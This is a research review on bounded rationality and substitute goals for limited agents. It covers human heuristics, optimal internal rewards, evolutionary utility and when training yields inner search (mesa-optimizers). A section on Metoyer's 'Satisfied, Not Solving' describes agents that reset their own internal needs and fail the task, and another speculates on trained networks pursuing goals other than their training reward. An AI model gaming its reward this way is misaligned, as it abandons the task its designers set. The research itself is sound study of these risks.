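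To test whether people do the same, Binz and colleagues had students predict which of two aliens would win a sports competition. Each student did thirty tasks of ten choices, with the same kinds of help as the networks. They chose correctly 68% of the time when they knew the order of importance and 74% of the time when they knew that high values were good. Without help, many students did little better than chance, so the researchers ran a simpler version with two features, where students chose correctly 72% of the time.

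In the two experiments with help, the researchers first compared each student's choices with the heuristics and several other models. They left out the limited network because its predictions were so similar to the heuristic's. When they added the network and pooled all the students' choices, it fitted better than any other model. It could account for students who used more than one feature, and for good first guesses by students who knew that high values were good. In the experiment without help, the network was the best model for 22 individual students.

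The comparison somewhat favours the network. One of its rivals was an ideal observer meant to make the best use of the evidence, but the researchers did not adjust this model for the help that students received. They also chose $\beta$ to fit the students' choices. However, response times, which they did not use to fit the model, provide some independent support. In all three experiments, students whose choices suggested a tighter limit also tended to respond faster (rank correlations of about 0.4).

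### Learning how to play unfamiliar games

People might also learn a heuristic in one set of problems and then use it in others where it works badly. Callaway, Griffiths and Karreskog Rehbinder (2023), in *Rational Heuristics for One-Shot Games*, tested this with 600 people who each played fifty different games online. In each game, two players each chose one of three options at the same time, and the two choices determined both players' points.

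Half the participants played mostly games of common interest, in which outcomes good for one player tended to be good for the other (a correlation of 0.9 between their payoffs). The other half played mostly games of competing interest (a correlation of −0.9).

The researchers predicted that the groups would learn different heuristics. When interests are shared, a good shortcut is "jointmax", which looks for an outcome that is good for both players by finding the one where the worse-off player gets the most. When interests conflict, a player can use "maximin", which chooses the option with the highest guaranteed payoff. Both take less effort than working out what the other player will do.

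After thirty rounds, the researchers began mixing in four games that were the same for both groups. One of them had these payoffs, with the player's own payoff first:

| | Other chooses 1 | Other chooses 2 | Other chooses 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose 1 | 8, 8 | 2, 6 | 0, 5 |
| Choose 2 | 6, 2 | 6, 6 | 2, 5 |
| Choose 3 | 5, 0 | 5, 2 | 5, 5 |

Jointmax picks option 1, since both players can get 8, and maximin picks option 3, which guarantees 5. In the common-interest group, 64% chose option 1 and 18% chose option 3. In the competing-interest group, 25% chose option 1 and 48% chose option 3.

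This difference alone doesn't show that the groups were using heuristics, because participants who correctly predicted what the others would do could have made the same choices by careful reasoning. Given how the rest of their group played, option 1 was worth about 5.5 points on average in the common-interest group, but only about 2.5 in the competing-interest group.

A version of the prisoner's dilemma gives better evidence. In this game, defecting never earned a player fewer points than cooperating, no matter what the other player did, and it usually earned more. Even so, 53% of the common-interest group cooperated, compared with 34% of the competing-interest group. Someone who wanted only points would have had no reason to cooperate, whatever they believed about the other player.

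Playing games of common interest might instead have made people care more about each other's points. Callaway and colleagues tested models that included this concern, but in those games the models mostly predicted choices less accurately than the heuristics did. In games of competing interest, the heuristics predicted choices about as well as a standard model in which players reason about each other's reasoning.

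Both heuristics choose an action from the payoffs shown on the screen, so evidence that people use them isn't evidence against reward pursuit.

### Costs chosen after the fact

Russell's warning about explaining mistakes after the fact also applies to explanations based on the effort of thinking. Suppose the flat hunter takes the first flat worth at least 0.6. This is too hasty if evaluating a flat takes effort worth 0.02, but right if the effort is worth 0.08. Any threshold between 0 and 1 can be justified by some level of effort.

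In a commentary published with Lieder and Griffiths's article, Bates, Sims and Jacobs object that resource-rational analysis doesn't restrict what can count as a limit. One study might assume that time is scarce and another that memory is, which could lead to theories that have little in common and merely fit the data. They suggest using a limit on information throughout, as in policy compression. Lieder and Griffiths reply that there are different kinds of limits, and that an information limit doesn't cover how much computation a person can do with the information. They think researchers should measure the limits independently where possible, for example by testing processing speed or working memory, and otherwise judge a model by how well it predicts behaviour it was not designed to explain.

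This test applies to the flat hunter's threshold. If flats were worth anything from 0 to 4, an effort of 0.08 per flat would imply a threshold of 3.2, or 80% of the maximum instead of 60%. A flat hunter who still settled for 60% would not be acting optimally given that effort.

In a similar test, Callaway and colleagues estimated one set of thinking costs for both groups from the first thirty ordinary games, then calculated the best heuristics for each group at those costs. These heuristics predicted the most common choice in 88% of the later games, compared with 80% for the standard model of players reasoning about each other. Heuristics fitted separately to each group's choices did hardly any better. The costs were still inferred from the participants' choices, not measured independently, but the researchers could not adjust them separately for each group to explain the difference between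 the groups.

Researchers have also derived a new heuristic before looking for it in people. Lieder and Griffiths describe a computer method that searched for the best strategy for choosing between bets when the stakes are low and one outcome is much more likely than the others. The method found a strategy that combines satisficing and take-the-best, in which a person checks what each bet pays for the most likely outcome and takes the first one that pays enough. In a later experiment, people used this strategy in the kinds of problems where it was best.

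In other tests, people fell short of the optimum. Lieder and Griffiths report that in simple perceptual tasks, people gather too much evidence before deciding, even though psychologists often accuse them of deciding too quickly. In a planning task, people achieved about 86% of the best possible balance between decision quality and time spent, and their planning steps matched the optimal strategy about 55% of the time.

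A theorist could try to explain away such failures by changing assumptions about the environment instead of about the resources that thinking uses. For example, people are bad at memorizing ten-digit numbers, and Lieder and Griffiths suggest that human memory may be suited to the environments in which it evolved rather than to the twenty-first century. This may well be true, but it also needs independent evidence.

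### When the best strategy is not a simple rule

These experiments show that a heuristic can be the best strategy for a limited agent, and that which heuristic is best can depend on the environment. But the best strategy may not be a simple heuristic. When Binz and colleagues gave their network no help with the features, it learned to weigh them separately, even under the same complexity limit that had produced heuristics in the other environments.

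Thinking for a long time can also be worthwhile when the stakes are high. Lieder and Griffiths say that spending thousands of hours on astrophysics can be completely resource-rational for someone who values advancing human knowledge above all else. Someone who doesn't care about astrophysics may do best to leave even serious misconceptions about it uncorrected.

People who use a simple strategy may still be capable of a more complex one. Earlier experiments had suggested that people use only a simplified representation of what they see when making decisions, perhaps because the brain's decision-making circuits have less capacity than its sensory ones. *Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) tested whether people were simplifying because the tasks allowed it. It redesigned a task over three experiments to make simple strategies less effective, and the last experiment produced clear evidence that people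 were using more complex representations. So an agent that follows a simple rule in an easy environment might switch to a more complex one in a harder environment, without any increase in its capacity.

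## Whether a limited agent gains from pursuing something other than the true reward

An agent's limits can change which goals are useful for it to pursue, as well as how it should choose its actions. A chess program that can't search to the end of the game may find no win among the lines of play it examines. It might win more often if its designer also rewarded it for taking the opponent's queen, even though the designer cares only about winning. Sorg (2011) uses this example in *The Optimal Reward Problem* to explain why a designer might give an agent goals that differ from the designer's own.

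### Choosing a reward for a limited agent

Call the reward by which the designer scores the agent the true reward, and the reward the agent tries to maximize the internal reward. The optimal reward problem is to find the internal reward that leads the agent to earn the most true reward:

$$R^* = \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[U(h) \;\big|\; h \sim M\langle G(R)\rangle\big].$$

Here $G(R)$ is the agent with internal reward $R$, $M$ is its environment, $h$ is everything that happens when the agent acts there, and $U(h)$ is the true return. The designer chooses $R$ from a set $\mathcal{R}$. If this set includes the true reward, the best internal reward can't do worse than the true reward, since the true reward is one of the options.

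*Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) compares six types of agent, which differ in their reward and in how well the designer has chosen their other settings, such as how far ahead they plan.

| | Settings the designer favours | Best settings within the limits | Best settings without limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| **True reward** | Conventional agent | Best limited agent with the true reward | Best unlimited agent with the true reward |
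| **Best internal reward** | Conventional agent with a better reward | Boundedly optimal agent | Unlimited agent |

Sorg and colleagues conjecture that in many environments, the boundedly optimal agent earns more reward than the best limited agent given the true reward. An unlimited agent can already maximize the true reward, so it should gain nothing from a different one. They therefore expect internal rewards to help less as an agent's limits loosen.

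The boundedly optimal agent resembles Russell and Subramanian's bounded-optimal program, but their program is the best of all those the machine can run, while this agent is the best of only one kind. Even for one kind of agent, the best settings are usually too hard to find, so the experiments compare agents in the left-hand column. This may exaggerate the benefit of an internal reward, because better settings might also have helped the agent with the true reward.

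### Planning too few steps ahead

In the first experiment, a simulated bird lives in a three-by-three grid. Each row is a corridor with a dead end on the right, and one corridor has a worm at that end. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The true reward is 1 for each worm it eats.

The bird sees the whole grid and plans a fixed number of steps ahead, using a model it learns from experience. From some positions, it has to look eight steps ahead to foresee a meal. If it can't look that far, all its actions seem equally worthless and it picks one at random.

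The internal reward has two parts. One is a reward for eating, and the other is

$$\beta_c\left(1 - \frac{1}{c}\right),$$

where $c$ is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same state. If $\beta_c$ is positive, the bird earns more for doing things it hasn't done recently. This makes it search the corridors systematically when the worm is too far away to plan for.

Sorg and colleagues looked for the best internal reward for each planning depth. It gave no gain at depth 0, because a bird that doesn't plan acts at random whatever its reward, or at depth 8 and above, because the true reward already led to optimal behaviour. It helped a great deal at the depths between. In some cases, a bird with the internal reward did at least as well as one that planned two steps further with the true reward.

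So tightening an agent's limits doesn't always make a substitute reward more useful. The bird has to be capable enough to act on the substitute, but not so capable that it doesn't need one.

### Why the true reward can do worse than chance

In the second experiment, the bird can plan any number of steps ahead, but it can see the worm only when they are on the same square. Its model treats the current observation as the complete state, so the bird can't take into account which corridors it has already checked.

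| Agent | Worms per step |
|---|---|
| True reward | 0.0000086 |
| Random actions | 0.0060 |
| Rewarded mainly for actions not tried recently | 0.0745 |
| Unlimited agent | 0.1153 |

Over 200,000 steps, the bird with the true reward ate fewer than two worms on average, while a bird acting at random ate about 1,200.

At first, the bird with the true reward doesn't know where food might be, so it wanders at random until it finds and eats a worm, say at the end of the top corridor. Its model then predicts that going there sometimes leads to a worm. The next worm appears in a different corridor and stays there until the bird eats it. But the bird returns to the top corridor, because its model predicts no food anywhere else.

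If the bird has found a worm there on one of ten visits, it estimates the chance of finding one at 1 in 10. After ninety more visits without a worm, it lowers the estimate to 1 in 100. This is still higher than its estimate of zero elsewhere, so it keeps returning to a corridor where the worm can't be. Singh, Lewis and colleagues report a version of the same experiment in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* and say that the model "hallucinates" food where the bird has found it before. A bird acting at random isn't misled by such a model, so it sometimes enters the right corridor.

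The bird with the best internal reward has the same faulty model, but its reward gives a weight of 0.989 to trying neglected actions and 0.147 to eating, so it soon moves on to another corridor. It still needs some reward for eating, or it would have little reason to eat a worm when it found one.

The comparison somewhat understates how well an agent can do with the true reward. A designer could have kept the true reward and set the planning depth to zero, in which case the agent would have acted randomly and obtained about 700 times as many worms. The internal reward still does about twelve times better than random actions.

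The internal reward also gives the bird a record of when it last took each action, which its model lacks. Some of the gain may therefore come from this extra memory rather than from a different goal. The unlimited agent, which uses its memory to track where the worm might be, does even better while pursuing only worms.

Potential-based reward shaping, another common method, adds rewards that can speed up learning without changing which policies are optimal. Singh and colleagues point out that shaping would not solve this bird's problem. The policy that is optimal in the bird's faulty model keeps it stuck, so the internal reward has to make a different policy optimal in that model.

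### Avoiding what the agent cannot model

Two further experiments use an internal reward that penalizes the bird for going where its model has recently made errors. The reward also includes a small, fading bonus for actions the bird has rarely tried, because otherwise the bird might never build a model.

One world has a dark room in the middle of the grid, and the bird can't tell the room's two squares apart. With the true reward, the bird keeps entering and leaving on the same side, expecting to sometimes come out on the other side. In the other world, a fan blows the bird away from the worm, and the bird with the true reward tries to push through. With the internal reward, the bird goes the long way round in both worlds, which is much faster.

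| Agent | Worms per step, dark room | Worms per step, fan |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.0044 | 0.0018 |
| True reward | 0.0138 | 0.0335 |
| Internal reward chosen for the dark room | 0.0895 | 0.0782 |
| Internal reward chosen for the fan | 0.0896 | 0.0806 |
| Best benchmark | 0.0903 | 0.0826 |

Each internal reward worked almost as well in the other world as in its own, so a good internal reward need not be finely tuned to one environment. But the two worlds are similar, since in both the bird does best by avoiding the place it can't model. If the only worms were inside the dark room, the same penalty might keep the bird from eating at all.

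The last experiment is a standard control task in which the agent swings a two-jointed arm until its tip rises above a line. The true reward is −1 for each step this takes. The agent uses Q-learning with a coarse description of the arm's position and speed. The best internal reward was approximately the height of the tip minus 0.1, on a scale where the line is at 0.5. This reward improved learning at every level of detail in the arm's description except the coarsest.

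This task has no discounting, so an agent that could hold the tip just below the line would collect more internal reward by never finishing. An internal reward that suits a limited agent might therefore be harmful in a more capable one.

### When the best internal reward reverses the designer's preferences

Sorg gives an example in which the best internal reward depends on how long the agent has to learn. A Q-learning agent lives in a grid with worms in one corner and fish in another. The designer values a worm at 0.04 and a fish at 1. Eating worms is easy, but to get a fish, the agent has to pick up a worm and carry it across the grid without eating it. It needs about 12,000 steps to learn this.

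If the agent has between 12,000 and 25,000 steps in total, it can learn to fish but won't have time to make up for what it lost while learning. The best internal reward then strongly rewards eating worms and punishes eating fish, the reverse of the designer's preference. If the agent has 26,000 steps or more, the best internal reward favours fish and punishes eating worms, which keeps the agent from eating its bait. Even with the best constant added to the true reward, the agent doesn't do better by fishing until it has about 40,000 steps.

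The switch also comes later if the agent takes more random actions, because it is then more likely to eat the worm on the way to the fish. A designer could not work out the best internal reward from the task and the true reward alone. If an agent with the reward that favours worms got more time than the designer expected, it would keep eating worms long after fishing had become worthwhile.

### The cost of finding a better reward

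The comparisons so far leave out the computing time needed to find a good internal reward. Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012) count this time in *Strong Mitigation*. They build an agent that divides its computing time between planning and learning a better internal reward, and compare it with one that spends all its time planning for the true reward.

In a small foraging task, learning a substitute reward was worthwhile only if the agent had less than about 0.22 milliseconds per decision. With more time, the agent did better by planning for the true reward, and when it could look eleven steps ahead, it acted optimally. This is further evidence that a substitute reward helps less as an agent becomes more capable.

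In the board game Othello, which has roughly $10^{28}$ positions, the agent that learned a reward also won more often than a conventional agent with the same computing time. Its internal reward assigned a learned value to holding each square, while the true reward depended only on the game's result. In a game this large, even an agent that examines hundreds of continuations per move can benefit from a substitute reward.

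### Why animals might want things other than offspring

Natural selection favours animals that leave more offspring, yet animals want many other things, such as food and sex. Singh and colleagues treat this as an optimal reward problem in which fitness replaces the designer's score. They look for the internal reward that gives the highest average fitness across a range of environments.

In one experiment, an agent lives in a grid with boxes in two of the four corners. The boxes' locations vary between environments but stay the same throughout the agent's life. Food escapes from an opened box unless the agent eats it immediately. In one version, the agent lives for 20,000 steps and there is no food during the first half.

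The researchers tried 54,000 internal rewards in this world. With the best one, the agent loses 0.05 on each hungry step, but only 0.01 if a box is half-open. This encourages it to play with the boxes while they are empty, so it already knows how to reach and open them when food appears. The reward reflects the fact that food comes in boxes in all the environments, and the agent learns where the boxes are. Some other rewards made the agent keep both boxes open even more often, but it then spent too little time eating.

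Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, argues that animals have too few offspring to learn from. Suppose each of an animal's young has a 60% chance of surviving on one food and a 50% chance on another. If the animal raises five young on each food, the better food will produce more survivors only about half the time, and fewer about a quarter of the time. An animal that enjoys nutritious food can tell which is better after a few meals. Its tastes reflect the experience of many ancestors, which is a much larger sample. Robson compares this to the chess program Deep Blue, which scored positions by the pieces left on the board because it couldn't search to the end of the game.

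Robson (2001), in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, adds that any rule that always maximizes expected offspring in problems of this kind implies a particular utility function. We could infer that function from the animal's choices, but the animal need not represent it.

### Desires that correct mistaken beliefs

Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, give a different reason why selection might favour a desire for food. An animal must decide whether to eat something that is risky to get. It survives to reproduce with probability $p$ if it eats and $q$ if it doesn't. The true difference is $\Delta = p - q$, but the animal has to rely on an estimate, $\delta$. If surviving is worth 1 to the animal and eating itself is worth $y$, it eats whenever $\delta + y > 0$.

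They prove that the best value of $y$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta \mid \delta = -y] = 0.$$

In other words, whenever the animal is undecided, eating and not eating should be equally good on average. If its estimates are already correct when it thinks it is equally likely to survive whether or not it eats, the best value of $y$ is zero. It then needs no appetite, because it will eat whenever it expects eating to help it survive.

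Suppose $q$ is always 1/3 and $p$ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The animal knows $p$ exactly, but its impression of $q$ is a random number between 0 and 1. With no appetite, it survives half the time. The best appetite is $y = 1/3$, which raises its chance of survival to 52.5%. This only partly makes up for the animal's mistaken belief, because if it knew that $q$ was 1/3, it would survive 55.6% of the time with no appetite at all.

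The best desires can even depend on options that an animal doesn't take. Samuelson and Swinkels suppose that early humans could judge the dangers of a hunt better than the risk of famine. A stronger desire for meat would make them more likely to eat what they had, but also more likely to go on a hunt they rightly thought was too dangerous. If they instead disliked leaving meat in front of them uneaten, they would have a stronger reason to eat it but no extra reason to hunt.

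All this assumes that selection can adjust desires more easily than beliefs. A mutation might make people like carrots slightly more, but it is much harder for mutations to build in knowledge of vitamin A and its effects on health. Samuelson and Swinkels conclude that if selection could provide accurate beliefs, animals that wanted only to maximize their expected number of descendants would do best.

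### From built-in rewards to trained agents

The agents in these experiments were designed to maximize whatever internal reward an outer search chose for them. Ordinary reinforcement learning has no such search. The true reward determines how training changes the network, but the network might just follow a rule, like the wall follower in the maze.

If training does produce a network that represents a goal and plans how to achieve it, training could favour some goals over others, much as the outer search does, because it favours networks with a high return. A network that plans poorly might earn more reward by pursuing a goal such as exploring neglected places than by pursuing reward itself.

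But training could also make the network better at planning or give it more accurate beliefs, which would reduce the advantage of a substitute. Samuelson and Swinkels's argument may apply less to neural networks than to animals, because training can change a network's beliefs as well as its goals. The experiments alone can't show which of these changes training would make, or whether language models pursue reward.

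Substitutes for the true reward should help less as an agent's limits loosen, but even a very capable agent could benefit from one if its environment were hard enough. Sorg points out that the real world is too large for an agent to model or learn exactly.

### A need that the agent can reset

An internal reward can fail badly if the agent has an easy way to satisfy it. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, trained agents to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. As well as a reward for reaching the goal, the agents had an internal reward based on three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need started at 0.5 and grew until the agent did something to relieve it. If $D$ is the sum of the squares of the three needs, the internal reward at each step was

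$$r_t = D_t - D_{t+1}.$$

These rewards add up over an episode to the starting value of $D$ minus its final value, because the other terms cancel. The total can therefore never exceed $3 \times 0.5^2 = 0.75$. This cap leaves an agent little to gain by gaming the reward, so it might seem to protect the reward from exploitation.

Metoyer gave some of the agents an extra action that reset all three needs to zero. Agents learned the task in 71 of 80 training runs without this action, but in only 2 with it. In a similar task, agents succeeded in all 20 runs without the reset action and in none of the 20 with it.

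The agents could have earned more by completing the task than by giving up on it. An agent that never reached the goal could earn at most 0.75 in total. In each of 200 sample layouts, an agent could earn at least 1.46 by resetting its needs once or twice and also reaching the goal. The trained agents earned only about 0.7. Networks of the same design usually learned the task when they had no reset action, so training seems to have missed a better policy that the networks could represent.

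The trained agents' actions remained close to random, and in two of the four settings they used the reset less often than chance, so they weren't simply pressing it over and over. Metoyer suggests that an agent acting at random already collects most of the internal reward, because it often happens to reset its needs. The frequent small rewards for resetting might then drown out the rare reward for reaching the goal. Metoyer did not test this explanation.

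In one of the settings, agents with only the task reward succeeded in 11 of 20 runs. Adding the needs raised this to 20, but adding the reset action as well lowered it to 1. A penalty of 0.01 for each reset raised it only to 3, while a penalty of 0.1 raised it back to 20.

Metoyer designed this internal reward by hand and makes no claim about rewards that evolution or learning might produce. An outer search that included the reset action would have rejected the internal reward in this setting, because agents did better with the task reward alone. But a search that ended before the agents gained the reset action could easily have selected the internal reward.

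## When one general procedure costs less than many special rules

The wall follower needs less storage and time than the route planner, but the route planner works in more kinds of maze. An agent that faces many kinds of environment could store a special rule for each, or one general procedure and a few facts about each. Which is better depends on how many environments there are and which resource is scarce.

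### A cost model

Suppose, for illustration, that each special rule takes 120 bits, and that the general procedure takes 10,000 bits plus 20 bits of facts about each environment. Covering $n$ environments then takes $120n$ bits with rules and $10{,}000 + 20n$ bits with the procedure. At 100 environments, both take 12,000 bits.

| Storage in bits | Environments the rules cover | Environments the procedure covers |
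|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 41 | None |
| 12,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 15,000 | 125 | 250 |

With 5,000 bits, the agent has to use rules because the procedure doesn't fit. With 15,000 bits, the procedure covers twice as many environments.

More storage doesn't always favour the procedure, though. Suppose there are only 200 environments. With fewer than 12,000 bits, the agent covers more of them with rules. Between 12,000 and 24,000 bits, it covers more with the procedure. With 24,000 bits or more, it can cover them all either way. So as a large agent's storage shrinks, the best design may change from rules to the procedure and back to rules.

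How often the agent meets each environment also matters. At 13,000 bits, the agent can cover 108 environments with rules or 150 with the procedure. If the 108 most common environments make up 99.9% of those it meets, the agent can gain almost nothing by using the procedure instead.

### When thinking takes too long

If the procedure takes 10,000 steps of computation per decision and the agent has time for only 1,000, the procedure is outside the agent's policy class, however much storage the agent has. The best the agent can do is store as many rules as will fit.

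Storage limits and time limits can therefore favour opposite choices. An agent with 15,000 bits of storage does best with the procedure if it has plenty of time and with rules if it has less, so knowing only that an agent is limited doesn't tell us which to expect.

An agent that can reason at length before acting has a looser time limit. If its working memory can hold the procedure's intermediate results, it can spread the 10,000 steps over ten periods of 1,000. A language model does something like this when it writes out its reasoning, since each new word involves another pass through the network. In the cost model, being able to wait would let an agent with 15,000 bits cover 250 environments instead of 125 without any new parameters, but the collision-avoidance system can't wait.

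Storage and time are separate in the model, which is most realistic for a network that can run the same parts repeatedly. A network that runs each layer once may need another copy of the relevant parts for every step of a search. If it does, a longer procedure takes more storage as well as more time.

### When training might produce a search

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) discusses when training would favour internal search, one kind of general procedure. In the paper's terms, a system is an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective it represents. A trained network that does this is a "mesa-optimizer".

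One argument rests on the premise that good performance requires a minimum amount of selection among possible policies. Each halving of the options counts as one bit of selection. Training can do this selection in advance by tuning the network's rules, or the network can do it when it has to act. Picking the best of 1,024 plans provides ten bits, so a search that tries plans one by one gains only one bit each time its computing time doubles.

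The next premise is that a diverse world spreads the work of training thinly. Suppose there are $N$ environments, each of which needs a completely different policy, and training can do $P$ bits of selection in total. Producing a network that does $x$ bits of its own selection uses up $f(x)$ of these. The rest is divided among the environments, so the best amount of search is

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \left(\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x\right).$$

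For example, suppose each bit of search takes 50 bits of training to produce. With 10 environments, adding a bit of search takes 5 bits of tuning away from each environment and gives back only 1. With 200 environments, it takes away a quarter of a bit and still gives back 1. With more than 50 environments, it is worth adding search up to the limit set by the network's computing power.

This argument assumes that a search algorithm is about as hard to produce for many environments as for a few. Hubinger and colleagues justify this by saying that a search algorithm looks much the same wherever it is used.

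The argument also assumes that training favours simple policies. A search can be a compact substitute for a complicated policy, even if there is only one environment. If a maze has 20,000 junctions with two choices at each, a list of the correct turns takes 20,000 bits. A program that finds its way through any maze might be much shorter.

Training also has to be able to produce the search algorithm through small improvements. If a partial search algorithm performs no better than none, gradient descent may never complete it. Hubinger and colleagues think a larger network is more likely to contain a search algorithm that training can find, although limiting the network's size also encourages compact policies. They expect memory to help, because a network that can save intermediate results has more time to finish a computation.

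They hypothesize that penalizing long descriptions favours search, while penalizing long running times favours rules worked out during training. This matches the cost model except when storage is so tight that the procedure doesn't fit. They also expect rules when developers use far more computation to train a network than to run it, and in simple tasks such as tic-tac-toe. These claims are theoretical, and the paper didn't test whether training produces searches under these conditions.

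### Shared rules and faster searches

The assumption that each environment needs a completely different policy is a weak point, because rules for different mazes could share, for instance, a way of recognizing walls. Suppose the rules share a library of 2,000 bits, and each rule then needs only 50 more bits instead of 120. The procedure then takes fewer bits than the rules only above 266 environments. With 15,000 bits, the agent could cover 260 environments with rules and 250 with the procedure, which reverses the earlier result.

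In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, Ivan Vendrov (2022) challenges the premise about simplicity. Human programmers often write a search because it is short and quick to write and leaves the work to the computer. But when a neural network is trained, the amount of computation per pass is fixed in advance. Vendrov's example is a network with 50 serial steps and 100 kilobytes for intermediate results. A search would use computation and memory that could have gone into a better set of rules. A procedure with a short description also has little advantage, since the network's parameters take up the same space whatever it learns.

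Vendrov makes an exception for tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as randomized mazes. If no shortcut works, searching uses no more computation than the alternatives, and a preference for simplicity could favour search.

Written reasoning weakens the objection about time. If the network writes 1,000 words before answering, it can perform up to 50,000 serial steps instead of 50. But for any calculation longer than 50 steps, the network has to fit the intermediate results into the words it writes.

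A network can also combine rules with search. In the discussion of Vendrov's post, one commenter expected networks to learn many heuristics and use them to search more efficiently. Suppose an agent has four options per move and time to examine 10,000 plans. It can look six moves ahead, since there are $4^6 = 4{,}096$ possible plans of that length. If a learned rule reliably eliminates two of the options at each move, the agent can look thirteen moves ahead, since only $2^{13} = 8{,}192$ plans remain. Tight time limits may therefore favour a short search guided by good rules.

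Vendrov and the commenters disagree partly about what "search" means. Vendrov uses it for evaluating many candidates and picking the best. Another commenter uses it for any method that can solve a broad range of problems, and points out that people solve hard problems mostly by thinking about subproblems and analogies. In this report, a general procedure could be either kind of search.

### Memorizing and generalizing

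*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) measured a similar trade-off in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. In one experiment, the network had to predict the next ball in a series drawn from an urn, given the earlier balls. The researchers generated $D$ urns at random before training and drew each series from one of them.

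The network could do this in two ways. It could memorize the training urns, work out which one the balls probably came from and predict accordingly. Or it could treat every urn as new and rely mainly on the frequencies it had seen so far.

Suppose there are just two training urns, one 90% red and one 10% red, and the network's input is a sequence of six red balls and four blue. A memorizing predictor assigns almost all the probability to the first urn, so it gives the next ball an 89% chance of being red. A generalizing predictor that initially treats every mixture of colours as equally likely gives it a 58% chance. The memorizer is more accurate on average for the training urns, but if the balls came from a new urn that is 60% red, the generalizer's estimate is much closer to the true chance.

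The memorizer needs a longer description when there are more urns, whereas the generalizer needs the same one. Wurgaft and colleagues propose that the network's preference for memorizing, expressed as log odds, is

$$\eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L - \ln 2\,\big(K_M^\beta - K_G^\beta\big).$$

Here $N$ is the amount of training, $\Delta L$ is how much better the memorizer predicts the training data, and $K_M$ and $K_G$ are the description lengths of the memorizer and generalizer. The remaining symbols are constants the researchers fitted to the networks' predictions. When $\eta$ is zero, the network gives both predictors equal weight.

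Early in training, the difference in complexity outweighs the memorizer's better predictions, so the network generalizes. With more training, those predictions count for more, and the network may switch to memorizing. Adding urns delays the switch more than proportionally. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, doubling the complexity term would quadruple the training needed, other things being equal.

The researchers also tested linear regression and classification tasks. Across 72 maps of how behaviour changed with training and the number of tasks, the formula's weight on memorizing correlated with the networks' behaviour at 0.98 or 0.99 for each type of task. Networks with wider layers memorized more, and their fitted penalty on complexity was smaller. This fits the idea that ample storage makes special solutions more practical.

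However, the networks that generalized early often switched to the memorizer later, so they were able to represent it. Their early behaviour reflects what training finds first as well as what the network can store. The experiments also involved only two main strategies. The researchers estimated complexity by compressing code, which may not reflect how hard a strategy is for a transformer to carry out. Finally, the generalizer isn't especially slow, so the results don't show what would happen if the general procedure needed much more time.

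### A short rule that is hard to learn

The game of Nim has a short general rule for perfect play, but the rule is surprisingly hard for neural networks to learn. Players take turns removing any number of matches from one heap, and whoever takes the last match wins. A winning move leaves an even number of ones in every column when the heap sizes are written in binary.

For heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, the only winning move is to take the whole heap of 9. Without the heap of 1, the only winning move is to take eight matches from the heap of 9 and leave one. A single match can change the winning move, so a player can't rely on what worked in a similar position.

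In *Impartial Games* (2022), Zhou and Riis trained an agent on these five heaps with a method modelled on AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. The agent struggled. With the same settings, it quickly mastered a version in which each player could take matches only from their own heaps, which removes the need to check whether numbers are odd or even. According to Queen Mary University of London's *AI's game-playing still has flaws, research shows*, training can work on small boards, but on larger ones the predictions become close to random.

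A time limit can also make such a rule impossible to compute. *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games* (2024) analyses a restricted type of network that corresponds to circuits with a fixed number of layers and a moderate number of parts. Such circuits can't work out whether a long string of bits contains an odd number of ones. But an agent that reads the bits one at a time needs only one bit of memory, which it flips whenever it sees a one. So a task that needs very little memory can still be impossible without enough sequential steps. The paper doesn't claim that all neural networks have this limit, and with five small heaps the difficulty may well come from training.

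Villani, Daniels and colleagues, in *Installing and Obstructing Heuristics* (2026), studied Nim as a reasoning task in ordinary language. The exact strategy in their task involves remainders, and training sometimes stalled at a cruder version. For example, if players may take one to five matches from a single heap, the winning move is to leave a multiple of six. A player who knows only to leave an even number, and picks randomly among the moves that do so, finds the winning move 40% of the time on average, compared with 20% for a player who picks completely at random, so training rewards the cruder rule before it produces the exact one.

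Villani and colleagues could make a network learn or avoid one of these heuristics by changing the order of the training examples. So a network may use a heuristic because of a search gap.

### Deeper networks

Adding layers to a network lets it compute more steps in sequence, while widening its layers mostly adds storage and parallel computation. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) compared added depth with added width in simulated robots that had to reach goals the researchers set. The robots learned from their own experience by predicting which future states their actions led towards.

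Increasing network depth from 4 to 64 layers improved performance 2-fold to 50-fold, often in sudden jumps. In one maze the jump came at 8 layers, and in another at 64. A simulated humanoid with a 4-layer network fell over or threw itself towards the goal, while one with 16 layers walked there upright. With 256 layers, a humanoid learned to vault over a wall.

Depth helped more than width. Networks with eight layers of 256 units did better than networks with four much wider layers in all three environments compared. A network with 32 layers of 256 units has about 2 million parameters, while one with four layers of 2,048 units has about 35 million, so the gains from depth don't come simply from more capacity to store rules.

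In a maze where the robot had to start by moving away from the goal, the 4-layer network seemed to score positions by their straight-line distance from the goal, without accounting for a wall. The 64-layer network's scores followed the layout of the maze. Straight-line distance is a good heuristic in an open field, but in this maze it leads the robot into the wall.

Wang and colleagues also trained robots only on goals up to 3 units away and tested them on goals farther away. The 4-layer networks could reach only the easiest goals, which were 4 units away. The 64-layer networks sometimes reached the hardest goals, on the far side of the wall, which suggests that they could to some extent combine short routes into longer ones.

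Deeper networks might have done better only because they explored more and so had better data. To check this, the researchers trained a deep and a shallow network on the same data, collected by a third network. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the third network was deep, but both did badly when the third network was shallow. So deeper networks both collected better data and made better use of it.

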